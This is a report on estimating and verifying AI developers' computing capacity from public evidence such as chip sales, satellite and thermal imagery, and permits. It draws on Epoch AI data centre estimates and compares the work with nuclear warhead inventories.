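# Estimating and Verifying Frontier AI Capability from Open Information

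## What an open inventory of AI capability contains

An open inventory of AI capability is a dated list of the computing power, research staff, buildings, electricity supply and existing models that an AI developer or country has, with an uncertainty range for each item. It is called "open" because it is based only on evidence that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, building permits, company accounts, published research and job advertisements.

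Such lists exist because developers publish little about the resources that limit what they can build. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company has can say something about the models it could train next year, but much less about whether those models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

### Chips, power and calculation

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the huge amount of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium chips. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 1,979 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or FLOP/s, on numbers in a low-precision 8-bit format.

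Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The research organization Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion operations a second, equals 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's newer GB200 equals 2.53. The conversion ignores memory, networking and software, so two fleets with the same H100e figure may not be equally good at training a model.

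Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Analysts measure a training run by its total FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at full rated speed would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one day, though real runs reach only part of the rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a million H100e could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. But developers need the same chips for inference. OpenAI, with around a billion users, used about half of its 2025 computing power for inference and the rest for research and training.

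The chips are housed in data centers. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings, generally less than 10 km apart, that run AI hardware under one hardware owner or facility operator. Analysts measure the size of a site by its IT power, which is the peak electrical power its computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overheads. The 96 sites on Epoch's list in late November 2026 had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total capacity. The ratio of total capacity to IT power, here 1.3, is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE).

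Ranking sites by power gives a different order from ranking them by compute, so an inventory that lists only megawatts can be misleading about which site has more compute. The largest site by power was Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had less power, at 946 megawatts, but more compute, at 1,112,000 H100e, probably because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less calculation per watt than Nvidia's recent ones.

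Almost every figure in this field comes with an interval. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1,743,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 1,251,000 to 2,185,000, meaning Epoch believes there is a 90% chance that the true number lies in that range. Epoch draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results forms the interval. One uncertain input is whether the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI disclosed includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch assigns a 10% chance that it does, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips. The interval reflects only the uncertainties that Epoch thought to include.

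### The chain of inference

The reasoning starts with chips and moves in turn to sites, developers, uses, training runs, general capability and finally hazardous capability, meaning a model's ability to contribute substantially to severe harm.

An open inventory starts with chips because their makers have to report earnings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes counts built from those reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage. The next part is a list of the sites where the chips are located. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the list covers an estimated 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Four out of five estimates of a site's IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

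An inventory also has to identify who uses each site. AI developers often rent their chips, and the contracts are often secret. Epoch AI estimates power for all 96 sites but names a user for only 71. Google DeepMind shares its parent company's fleet with advertising systems and cloud customers, and Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ran from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100e.

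An analyst who knows a developer's total compute still doesn't know how the developer uses it. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced its models. An analyst who assumed that OpenAI used its whole fleet for one training run would therefore have greatly overstated the size of that run. A model's performance also depends on algorithms, data and the skill of the staff, none of which are visible in satellite images.

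Each link adds its own error, and the total error depends heavily on whether those errors are related. Suppose four links are each within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five. If the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the final figure is within a factor of about 2 four times out of five. If the errors are all in the same direction because the analyst used one wrong assumption throughout, that factor rises to 1.4 to the fourth power, or 3.8.

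That arithmetic works only for things that can be counted. Someone with access to meters or records could determine how many chips a site holds, who rents them and how many FLOP a run took. General capability has many partial measures but no single agreed unit, and hazardous capability is even further from having one. It would be hard even to define an interval around "able to help substantially with a biological weapon", for example.

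Analysts can also start from evidence partway between chips and capability. OpenAI's power disclosure lets an analyst estimate its compute without finding any of its data centers, and anyone can test a released model directly, whatever hardware produced it. Starting from the chips matters most for models that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Who makes these estimates, and who uses them

Epoch AI maintains the broadest set of free data that this report uses. Besides data on chips and sites, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists databases of developers' revenue, funding and staff, and a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. SemiAnalysis, a commercial firm, also uses satellite images to track data centers, but it sells its model to companies, and outsiders cannot check the model.

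*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares satellite images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcement. The builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that the foundations were not yet fully laid, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

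These compilers are less independent than their number suggests. The FAS report draws on Epoch's project, and the report's author had annotated satellite images for Epoch, so agreement between the two does not amount to two separate confirmations.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its intended readers. This kind of evidence has produced some of its clearest results for local residents. In April 2025, an aerial photograph of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

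Governments know more than outsiders, though outsiders can't easily tell how much more. Governments have their own satellites, intercepted communications, and customs and export-license records, and they can compel companies to hand over documents. The United States also reviews some models before release and keeps the findings secret. When an outsider estimates a number, an official may already have the actual one.

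### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear analysts have worked under that condition for decades. The Nuclear Notebook, a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has published estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals since May 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Nuclear Notebook*. FAS staff now write the column. Politicians also rely on it. In *Nuclear Research Highlighted by Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Kristensen reports that Senator John Kerry used its figure for Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons in a 2010 hearing on the New START arms treaty.

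In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) combine material from governments, media and industry with commercial satellite images. They check each data point against several sources and, where they can, against private conversations with officials.

The estimates became credible mainly because the US government has several times published the true number afterwards. In May 2010 a government fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, gave 5,113 warheads for September 30, 2009. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the FAS estimate of February 2009 was off by only 87 warheads, an error under 2%. In 2014 the analysts estimated 4,650 warheads, and the official figure was 4,804, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The official figure for September 2020 was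 3,750 warheads, or 50 fewer than the analysts had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*.

The 2009 result is the most impressive of the three. By 2020 the analysts could start from an official figure of 3,822 for September 2017, and repeating it would have missed by only 72. All three tests also concern the United States, the most transparent nuclear state. Nobody has published the true number for Israel or North Korea, so a good record on the United States is weak evidence of how large the errors are for those countries.

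*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated page, puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. Footnotes to most entries give the basis for the number or the reason to doubt it. Kristensen and colleagues claim more confidence in their estimates for the United States, Britain and France than for Russia, and more for Russia than for China, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea.

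Kristensen and colleagues also revise their estimates in public. In March 2026 US Strategic Command put Russia's arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them strategic (long-range). Kristensen and colleagues had a matching count of the strategic warheads, but they revised their count of the others to about 1,794, for a total of 4,400. The shorter-range warheads are harder to count because nearly every launcher for them can also fire conventional weapons, so the number of launchers doesn't show the number of warheads. AI capability is even harder to judge this way, since a data center looks the same from above whatever its models can do. The revision also has a drawback. Kristensen and colleagues warn that public figures on Russia come mainly from the US military, which tends to favor worst-case estimates, and that reports citing one another can create an echo chamber.

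Kristensen and Korda, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2021, explain that a state's stock of plutonium and enriched uranium sets only an upper limit on its warheads, because states keep some material in reserve and warhead designs differ in how much they use. Analysts who assumed that Israel used all its material arrived at 200 to 400 warheads, while SIPRI estimates fewer than 100. An AI developer's total compute likewise sets only an upper limit on its training runs, so dividing that total by the compute needed for one run overstates the number of runs.

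The analogy fails here because a trained model is a file that can be copied, whereas each additional warhead needs its own plutonium. Whoever steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released, gains most of the capability without the chips or staff that produced it. Copying leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Running the copy still takes chips, though far fewer than training the model did. A country's stock of compute therefore limits what it can train by itself, but not which models it may already hold.

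### The form of an entry

A usable entry includes the item, the date, a central value, an interval, the sources, the confidence and what would change the estimate. Epoch AI's records already contain most of this. Epoch marks owners and users as "confident", "likely" or "speculative" and notes whether a chip count comes from a company disclosure or an estimate. The example below rearranges Epoch's data on Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, and adds an interval and a last row.

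| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | AI computing capacity at Stargate Abilene; Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them |
| Date | Late November 2026 |
| Central value | 824 MW of IT power; about 1,019,000 H100e |
| Interval | Roughly 590 to 1,150 MW (80%), from the general error factor of 1.4 given by Epoch AI |
| Sources | Satellite images, regulatory filings, company reports; six figures for the site's total power |
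| Confidence | High for owner and user; lower for the chips, since at least part of the count is an estimate |
| What would change it | A chip count from Oracle or OpenAI; proof of a different chip type; images of idle buildings |

The interval is probably too wide for this site, because Epoch has more evidence on Abilene than on most others. It covers only the possible error in the megawatts. The confidence label is a separate measure of how sure Epoch is that OpenAI is the one using them, and a mistake there would credit a million H100e to the wrong developer.

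An inventory must carefully define what it counts, or two honest compilers will disagree. Russia has 4,400 warheads or 5,420, depending on whether one counts retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that its totals for OpenAI and Anthropic could shift by 10% to 25% depending on how one counts the chips that cloud companies use to run those developers' models for cloud customers.

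The date of an entry matters far more in an AI inventory than in a warhead inventory. The US warhead stockpile shrank by about 2% between September 2017 and September 2020. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene on March 24, 2026 was 206 megawatts and 254,674 H100e, with two buildings in operation. By late November, the power and H100e figures had both exactly quadrupled, which suggests that Epoch multiplies a figure for one building by the number of buildings. If so, an error in the per-building figure repeats across the campus instead of averaging out, and a reliable chip count from any one building would correct the whole entry.

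## Estimating a data center's computing power from images and permits

Epoch inferred its figure of about 127,000 H100e for each building at Abilene without seeing the chips. An analyst finds the building, identifies its cooling equipment, estimates electrical power from the cooling, and then estimates the number of chips from the power.

According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz objected in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and the power they use are hard to determine from satellite images. The FAS accepts this for the chips but argues that images still support broad estimates of a site's capacity. The cases below mostly support the FAS's view on power, but Heim and Pilz's objection about chips is valid wherever no company has disclosed what it installed.

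### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then looks for them in images. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted Epoch to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Epoch's analysts knew only that some were in Madison County, so they looked for large areas of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A search can also turn up other sites. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, the analysts found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

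The FAS doubts that analysts can find a data center from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. The Mississippi case doesn't really contradict this, since Epoch already knew the county and the company. Sites under about 100 MW are even harder to find, because some occupy existing commercial buildings and news reports are less likely to mention them.

After finding a candidate building, analysts look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators are thinner boxes without fans, set in a regular row along the building's side. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States, it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China, it is often inside a building, and the FAS says the same is true in hot, dry countries such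 as the United Arab Emirates. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

According to the FAS, most of these features can be identified only in images with a resolution of 50 cm per pixel or better. The small fans on some chillers show up clearly only in images sharper than 30 cm. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have a resolution of 10 m, which is enough to show land clearing and new buildings but not fans. Recent high-resolution images can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so an analyst with a small budget may have to work with old ones.

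Even when analysts identify a building correctly, they may not know whether it runs AI. Meta's Prometheus site mixes ordinary data centers, rented space and tents. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an industry expert told Epoch in 2026 that five of the data centers it had counted were not the ones Meta had fitted with 129,000 H100s, and that one tent was not for AI. Removing them cut the site's projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. The expert had inside knowledge that a better image probably could not have supplied.

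### Dating construction

Analysts date a site by comparing images taken months apart. The FAS lists the stages in order: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, when the operator tests the equipment and brings it into use. Images of the floor taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the builder plans to install.

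Commissioning is the hardest stage to put a date on because it happens mostly indoors, so Epoch AI relies on rules of thumb. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* assumes that a building at Amazon's Indiana campus starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, but adds four months for the two newest buildings because their outside equipment was unfinished. The evidence in Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* includes images from September 2025, when many cars were neatly parked beside Building 1 while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Epoch dates Building 2's start to December 24, 2025, because a filing with a Texas regulator gave that day for the completion of its data halls and the images were consistent with it.

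These dates can be wrong by months. Epoch had estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene began operating on April 1, 2026. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, only enough for Buildings 1 and 2, so Epoch moved the date to late May. That may still have been too early. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* (2026) cites a press release from the builder, Crusoe, as evidence that the two buildings were not yet online in June. At the time they would have made up half of the site's compute, about 255,000 H100e.

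Company announcements are a risky substitute for images and permits. Khazna, the builder of the Ajman site, announced in October 2024 that the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, it was giving December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase". Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the FAS, so the first date was implausible when Khazna announced it.

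### Reading permits

Data centers normally need air-quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. Many local governments in the United States publish the permit documents online. These documents are often the best evidence of what a company plans to build, and sometimes contain blueprints.

The permit for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, contains a lot of information but is easy to miss. The applicant is Westwood Solutions LLC, and the state's public notices do not mention Google, so an analyst who searched the state's records for "Google" might well have found nothing. One of these notices, the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Westwood Solutions LLC* (2025), gave the public a month to inspect the draft operating permit and comment.

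The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 82 backup generators for the first two buildings, with the most fuel each can burn per hour. The total is about 2,020 million British thermal units an hour, or 590 MW of heat. Large diesel generators convert roughly 35% to 40% of the heat in their fuel into electricity, so the site has perhaps 205 to 235 MW of backup power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the two buildings at 158 MW of IT power, or about 190 MW in total if overheads add 20%. The generators could therefore supply the whole load with a little to spare, as operators often intend.

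Taking on-site generating capacity as the peak load would understate the Abilene campus's power demand by a factor of about three. Permit documents show an initial 360 MW of on-site gas turbines, according to Cleanview, a commercial tracker of energy and data center projects, but the finished campus can draw about 1,150 MW. Epoch warns that backup capacity well below peak load is increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

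Permits also reveal expansion before images can show it. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC* proposed to allow another 76 main generators and 24 cooling towers at Omaha. Epoch expects two more buildings there because enough land is clear for them. The number of generators is consistent with that, since the first two buildings have 81 of those types. But 24 towers is more than two buildings would need if they matched the first two, which have only 14. Either some of the new towers belong to the third building or Google plans more cooling per building, in which case Epoch's estimate may be too low because it assumes each new building will match the old ones.

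Utility documents can help in the same way. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility marked two substations on a satellite image and gave their capacities as 8 and 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the FAS inferred it had the same capacity. The utility's plans confirmed another 150 MW, although the older substation turned out to supply 142 MW. The FAS needed a labeled substation nearby for comparison, which most sites don't have.

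Some sites have no permits online, particularly outside the United States. Others have them in an unexpected place. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. A search of Tennessee's records alone would probably have missed them.

### From fans to megawatts

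Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media that this makes cooling a useful clue when direct information about power is missing.

An analyst first has to identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans. An air-cooled chiller has many small ones; each chiller at Abilene has 24. Epoch's analysts count the units and fans and measure the fans' diameter or the unit's floor area. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model that they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products. Two formulas turn the result into power:

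IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which makes the cooling capacity somewhat larger than the IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators. These figures are higher than the averages companies publish (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), partly because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

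Epoch's best-known check of this model is at Omaha. The caption to its satellite image describes one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit allows a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion treats 3 gallons per minute as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the caption's figure.

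But the permit gives that flow for 14 towers in two buildings. Seven towers would have half that flow, which corresponds to about 106 MW. If Epoch's model produced 210.5 MW for seven towers, it was wrong by a factor of two. More likely, the figure covers both buildings and the caption is wrong. Epoch's record for the site lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, and Cleanview lists Building 1 at 87 MW, both of which support the lower figure.

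Dividing 106 MW of cooling by 79 MW of IT power implies an overhead of about 1.34, which is above the 1.2 that should be the maximum for a Google site. One spare tower per building would explain the discrepancy, since counting only the other six gives an overhead of 1.15, but that is a guess.

The Omaha match is also limited because the permit's flow rate is a nominal rating for the equipment. It can confirm that Epoch's analysts read the towers correctly, but not how much heat the towers remove in practice. That depends on the weather and on fan speed, which can't be seen from above. Product specifications suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions.

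Epoch reports much smaller errors in practice. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those same cases, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new sites, and the general error factor of 1.4 is the safer guide. Some individual estimates are less precise than that. According to the FAS, Epoch's calculations for the first Colossus site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW.

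### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips follows from dividing the site's IT power by the power that each installed chip needs:

Chips = IT power ÷ power per installed chip

Each installed chip requires much more power than the figure on its data sheet, because the processors, memory, networking and storage that support it also draw power. At a site with 100 MW of IT power and Nvidia's GB200 systems, each GPU draws up to 1,200 watts, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for computing equipment outside the servers, which gives about 2,090 watts per GPU, so the site holds about 47,800 GPUs. Each performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 2.53 times as many as an H100, so the total is about 121,000 H100e.

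Applying Epoch's factor of 1.4 gives a range from about 86,000 to 169,000 H100e. That range assumes that the chip type is right and that the building is full.

The overheads seem reasonably reliable. They imply about 132 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs, while Lockwood gives 140 kW for the same racks at a Microsoft data center. Using Lockwood's figure would lower the chip count by only about 6%.

Careless reading of product names and data sheets can cause larger errors. Nvidia usually advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Most training runs do not use it, so the advertised number is twice the relevant one. The name "GB200" is also confusing because it strictly means a module with two GPUs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building at Abilene, while *Vulcan Weekly Research*, from the commercial monitoring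 firm SynMax, lists up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 units" in each. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so taken literally that would be up to 3.6 million GPUs in one building. Crusoe's figure must refer to individual GPUs, because even 50,000 two-GPU modules would need about 209 MW of IT power, twice what the building has.

Usually nobody discloses the chip type, so Epoch infers it from the data center's owner and opening date. It assumes chips start running about one quarter after they are sold. For a Google building that opens in early 2026, for instance, Epoch assumes a mix of Google's two most recent TPUs at that time.

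Sometimes the building also suggests which chip it holds. Epoch AI's *Records* describes slightly larger chillers on the later buildings at Abilene, which suggested the same number of servers with slightly more power each, and therefore Nvidia's newer B300 instead of the B200. A mistake here would barely matter, because Epoch lists the same H100e for every building there.

A wrong assumption about which chips a data center uses can greatly change the estimate of its computing power. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the estimate for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, though the power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had previously assumed about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and based the new estimate on an assumed mixture of that chip, two other Huawei models and Nvidia's H20.

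Dividing Epoch's H100e by its IT power for several sites shows how far the chip type can move the answer.

| Site | Chips, as Epoch estimates them | H100e per 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu | Several Huawei Ascend models and Nvidia H20 | 27,000 |
| Google Omaha, Building 1 | Older Google TPUs | 51,000 |
| New Carlisle, Buildings 1–7 | Amazon Trainium2 | 75,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 124,000 |
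| Google Omaha, Building 3 | Newer Google TPUs | 141,000 |

The highest value is about five times the lowest. Buildings 1 and 3 at Omaha have the same power and owner, yet Epoch estimates that Building 3 has almost three times as much compute, largely because it opened two years later. The range in H100e for a site with an unknown owner therefore has to be much wider than the range in megawatts.

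### Six estimates of one building

Analysts can compare more kinds of evidence for Abilene than for any other site. Epoch has six estimates of its total power, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

That choice matches the estimate from chips. Fifty thousand GPUs at about 2,090 watts each need 105 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.4 brings the total to about 147 MW. The match is probably deliberate, because Epoch considers a known chip count better evidence than cooling equipment.

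A stronger check came on September 10, 2026, when an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts", were now with the customer. That works out to 103 MW per building. Epoch's estimate at the time was about 105 MW, 2% too high, and Epoch lowered it to 103 MW in late October. However, this was not a blind test, because Crusoe had already reported 103 MW per building. Oracle and Crusoe may also have been quoting the same design document.

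Differing definitions of power also cause confusion among the six estimates. SynMax gives each building 120 MW, which matches neither the IT power of 103 MW nor any of Epoch's estimates of total power, possibly because it measures something different. An analyst who combines figures from several trackers without checking whether they include cooling can introduce an error of 20% to 40%, even without misjudging the site itself.

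### When the cooling misleads

The worst known error was in the estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch's analysts mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model estimated 1.5 GW for one building. They rejected that figure as unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned what the equipment was.

The mistake is understandable because Fairwater's fans are only slightly larger than Omaha's. Fairwater pumps hot water out to cooling "fins" on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool it before it returns to the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists 369 MW of IT power for the building, or about 2 MW per fan. Each Omaha fan accounts for about 7.5 MW of cooling, in towers that evaporate water, which carries away far more heat than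 warming the air does. Scaling the Omaha number up for the Fairwater fans' area and multiplying by 172 gives about 1.6 GW, close to what Epoch's model produced.

Epoch caught the error only because the result was absurd. A misreading that inflated the estimate for a site by 50% would have looked plausible and might still be in the data.

Forecasts for Fairwater have also changed substantially. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of total power by late 2027 from four buildings of around a gigawatt each, though Epoch warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. Epoch now expects eleven buildings with 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. Part of the change reflects new plans rather than a misreading. By May 2026, satellite images showed builders regrading the land northwest of the first two buildings for nine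 new ones in place of the original design.

Amazon's standard data centers draw in outside air directly and have no obvious fans outside, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover them. New Carlisle, the biggest site Epoch has found, is one of these. Epoch estimates its power from regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reports. Satellite images are used mainly for dates and contribute very little to the power estimate.

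The result still looks sound. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch estimated 300,000 H100e for the seven buildings then operating, which is equivalent to about 455,000 Trainium2 chips, roughly 10% fewer than Amazon's figure. Cleanview concluded from its own satellite images that the site passed 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch estimated 910 MW of IT power for that month, or about 1,090 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2, so the two estimates agree if Cleanview's figure includes cooling.

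Epoch expects buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as companies pack more power into each one. The two newest buildings at New Carlisle may already be a sign of this, since workers were still installing generators and cooling equipment around them in June 2026.

### What heat adds

In an ordinary satellite photograph, a finished data center looks much the same whether its chips are busy or switched off. Thermal images can help, because cooling equipment is warmer when it is removing heat than when it is idle.

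SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Abilene and found that all the heat exchangers on Buildings 1 and 2 were warm. It seems to have published the images in early December 2025, a few weeks before the date Epoch gives for Building 2 becoming fully operational. The two accounts are compatible if the building was running with only some of its chips. SynMax gives July 31, 2025 for both buildings, but that date comes from another data provider, not from its own images.

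Warm heat exchangers are good evidence that equipment inside the building is using a lot of power, but they can't show which chips are running or whether those chips are training a model, serving customers or being tested. SynMax therefore goes too far in calling the heat "definitive evidence" of AI workloads on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Uniform warmth may not show that the building is full either, since the exchangers could share the same circulating water.

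Thermal satellites could make such checks routine at sites that drones can't reach. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images at 3.5 m resolution can reveal when a site starts up and which of its substations and cooling units are under load, often days or weeks before any announcement. SatVu sells these images, and it doesn't name any AI data center whose startup it detected this way. It launched a second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. The FAS lists thermal imaging of working data centers as a subject for future research.

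If the claims hold up, heat measurements would mainly improve estimates of when chips begin to run. Epoch AI's rules about roofs and parked cars give guesses at those dates, while heat is much closer to a direct observation. Estimates of capacity would improve less. Data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, so an accurate measurement of heat on one day would show that day's load and not the maximum. Heat also does not distinguish AI from other kinds of computing, and the site in Rockdale, Texas, that SatVu uses to demonstrate its images is a bitcoin mine.

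## Counting the world's AI chips and setting a limit on what is hidden

A list of data centers includes only the sites that someone has found. To see how much is missing, analysts count the chips that manufacturers have sold and compare the total with the chips at known sites. The difference is mostly ordinary commercial capacity that nobody has mapped, but it would also include any secret AI cluster.

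### From revenue to chips

Most AI chip companies don't publish unit sales, so the counts in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly start with reported revenue:

Chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ its average price

Nvidia reports its data center revenue separately and splits it into computing and networking. Computing revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. It takes chip prices from press reports and analysts. In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. At Epoch's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, that comes to 262,000 to 333,000 GPUs, or about 660,000 to 840,000 H100e.

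Epoch's model can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each Blackwell GPU, so the number of Blackwell GPUs was 3 million, and an analyst who missed this would have doubled it. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total number of GPUs is only about 2% too low, but its total compute is about 7% too low because it undercounts Blackwells, each of which counts as 2.53 H100e.

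Counting Google's chips takes an extra step because Google uses them itself and has no sales to report. It buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Epoch attributes about $12 billion of that to Google's TPUs and estimates each TPU's price by adding Broadcom's likely profit to the cost of the parts. For the newest model of 2025, this gives about $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000. Using the lower price would raise the count of that model by half.

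Together, the tracked companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, about half of them in that year. Most of Epoch's intervals for individual entries extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. Epoch believes the chip designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, which could still be as much as 2 million H100e.

The 2025 total is well out of date. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions have grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total sales in 2026 grew at the average rate, the cumulative total would be around 45 million H100e by the end of the year.

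### The ceiling from packaging and memory

Analysts can also estimate how many chips the industry can make. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory placed next to the processor, and an advanced packaging step to connect the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce agreements on AI, notes that only three companies make this memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging. Nobody can make millions of leading AI chips, even secretly, without these few suppliers.

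Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database that estimates how much of the packaging and memory supply the main chip designers use. Epoch AI estimates packaging capacity from reports of how many wafers TSMC can process each month, and memory output from suppliers' disclosures and market shares. It then works out how much packaging and memory the chips in its sales database would have needed, allowing for manufacturing delays and unsold stock.

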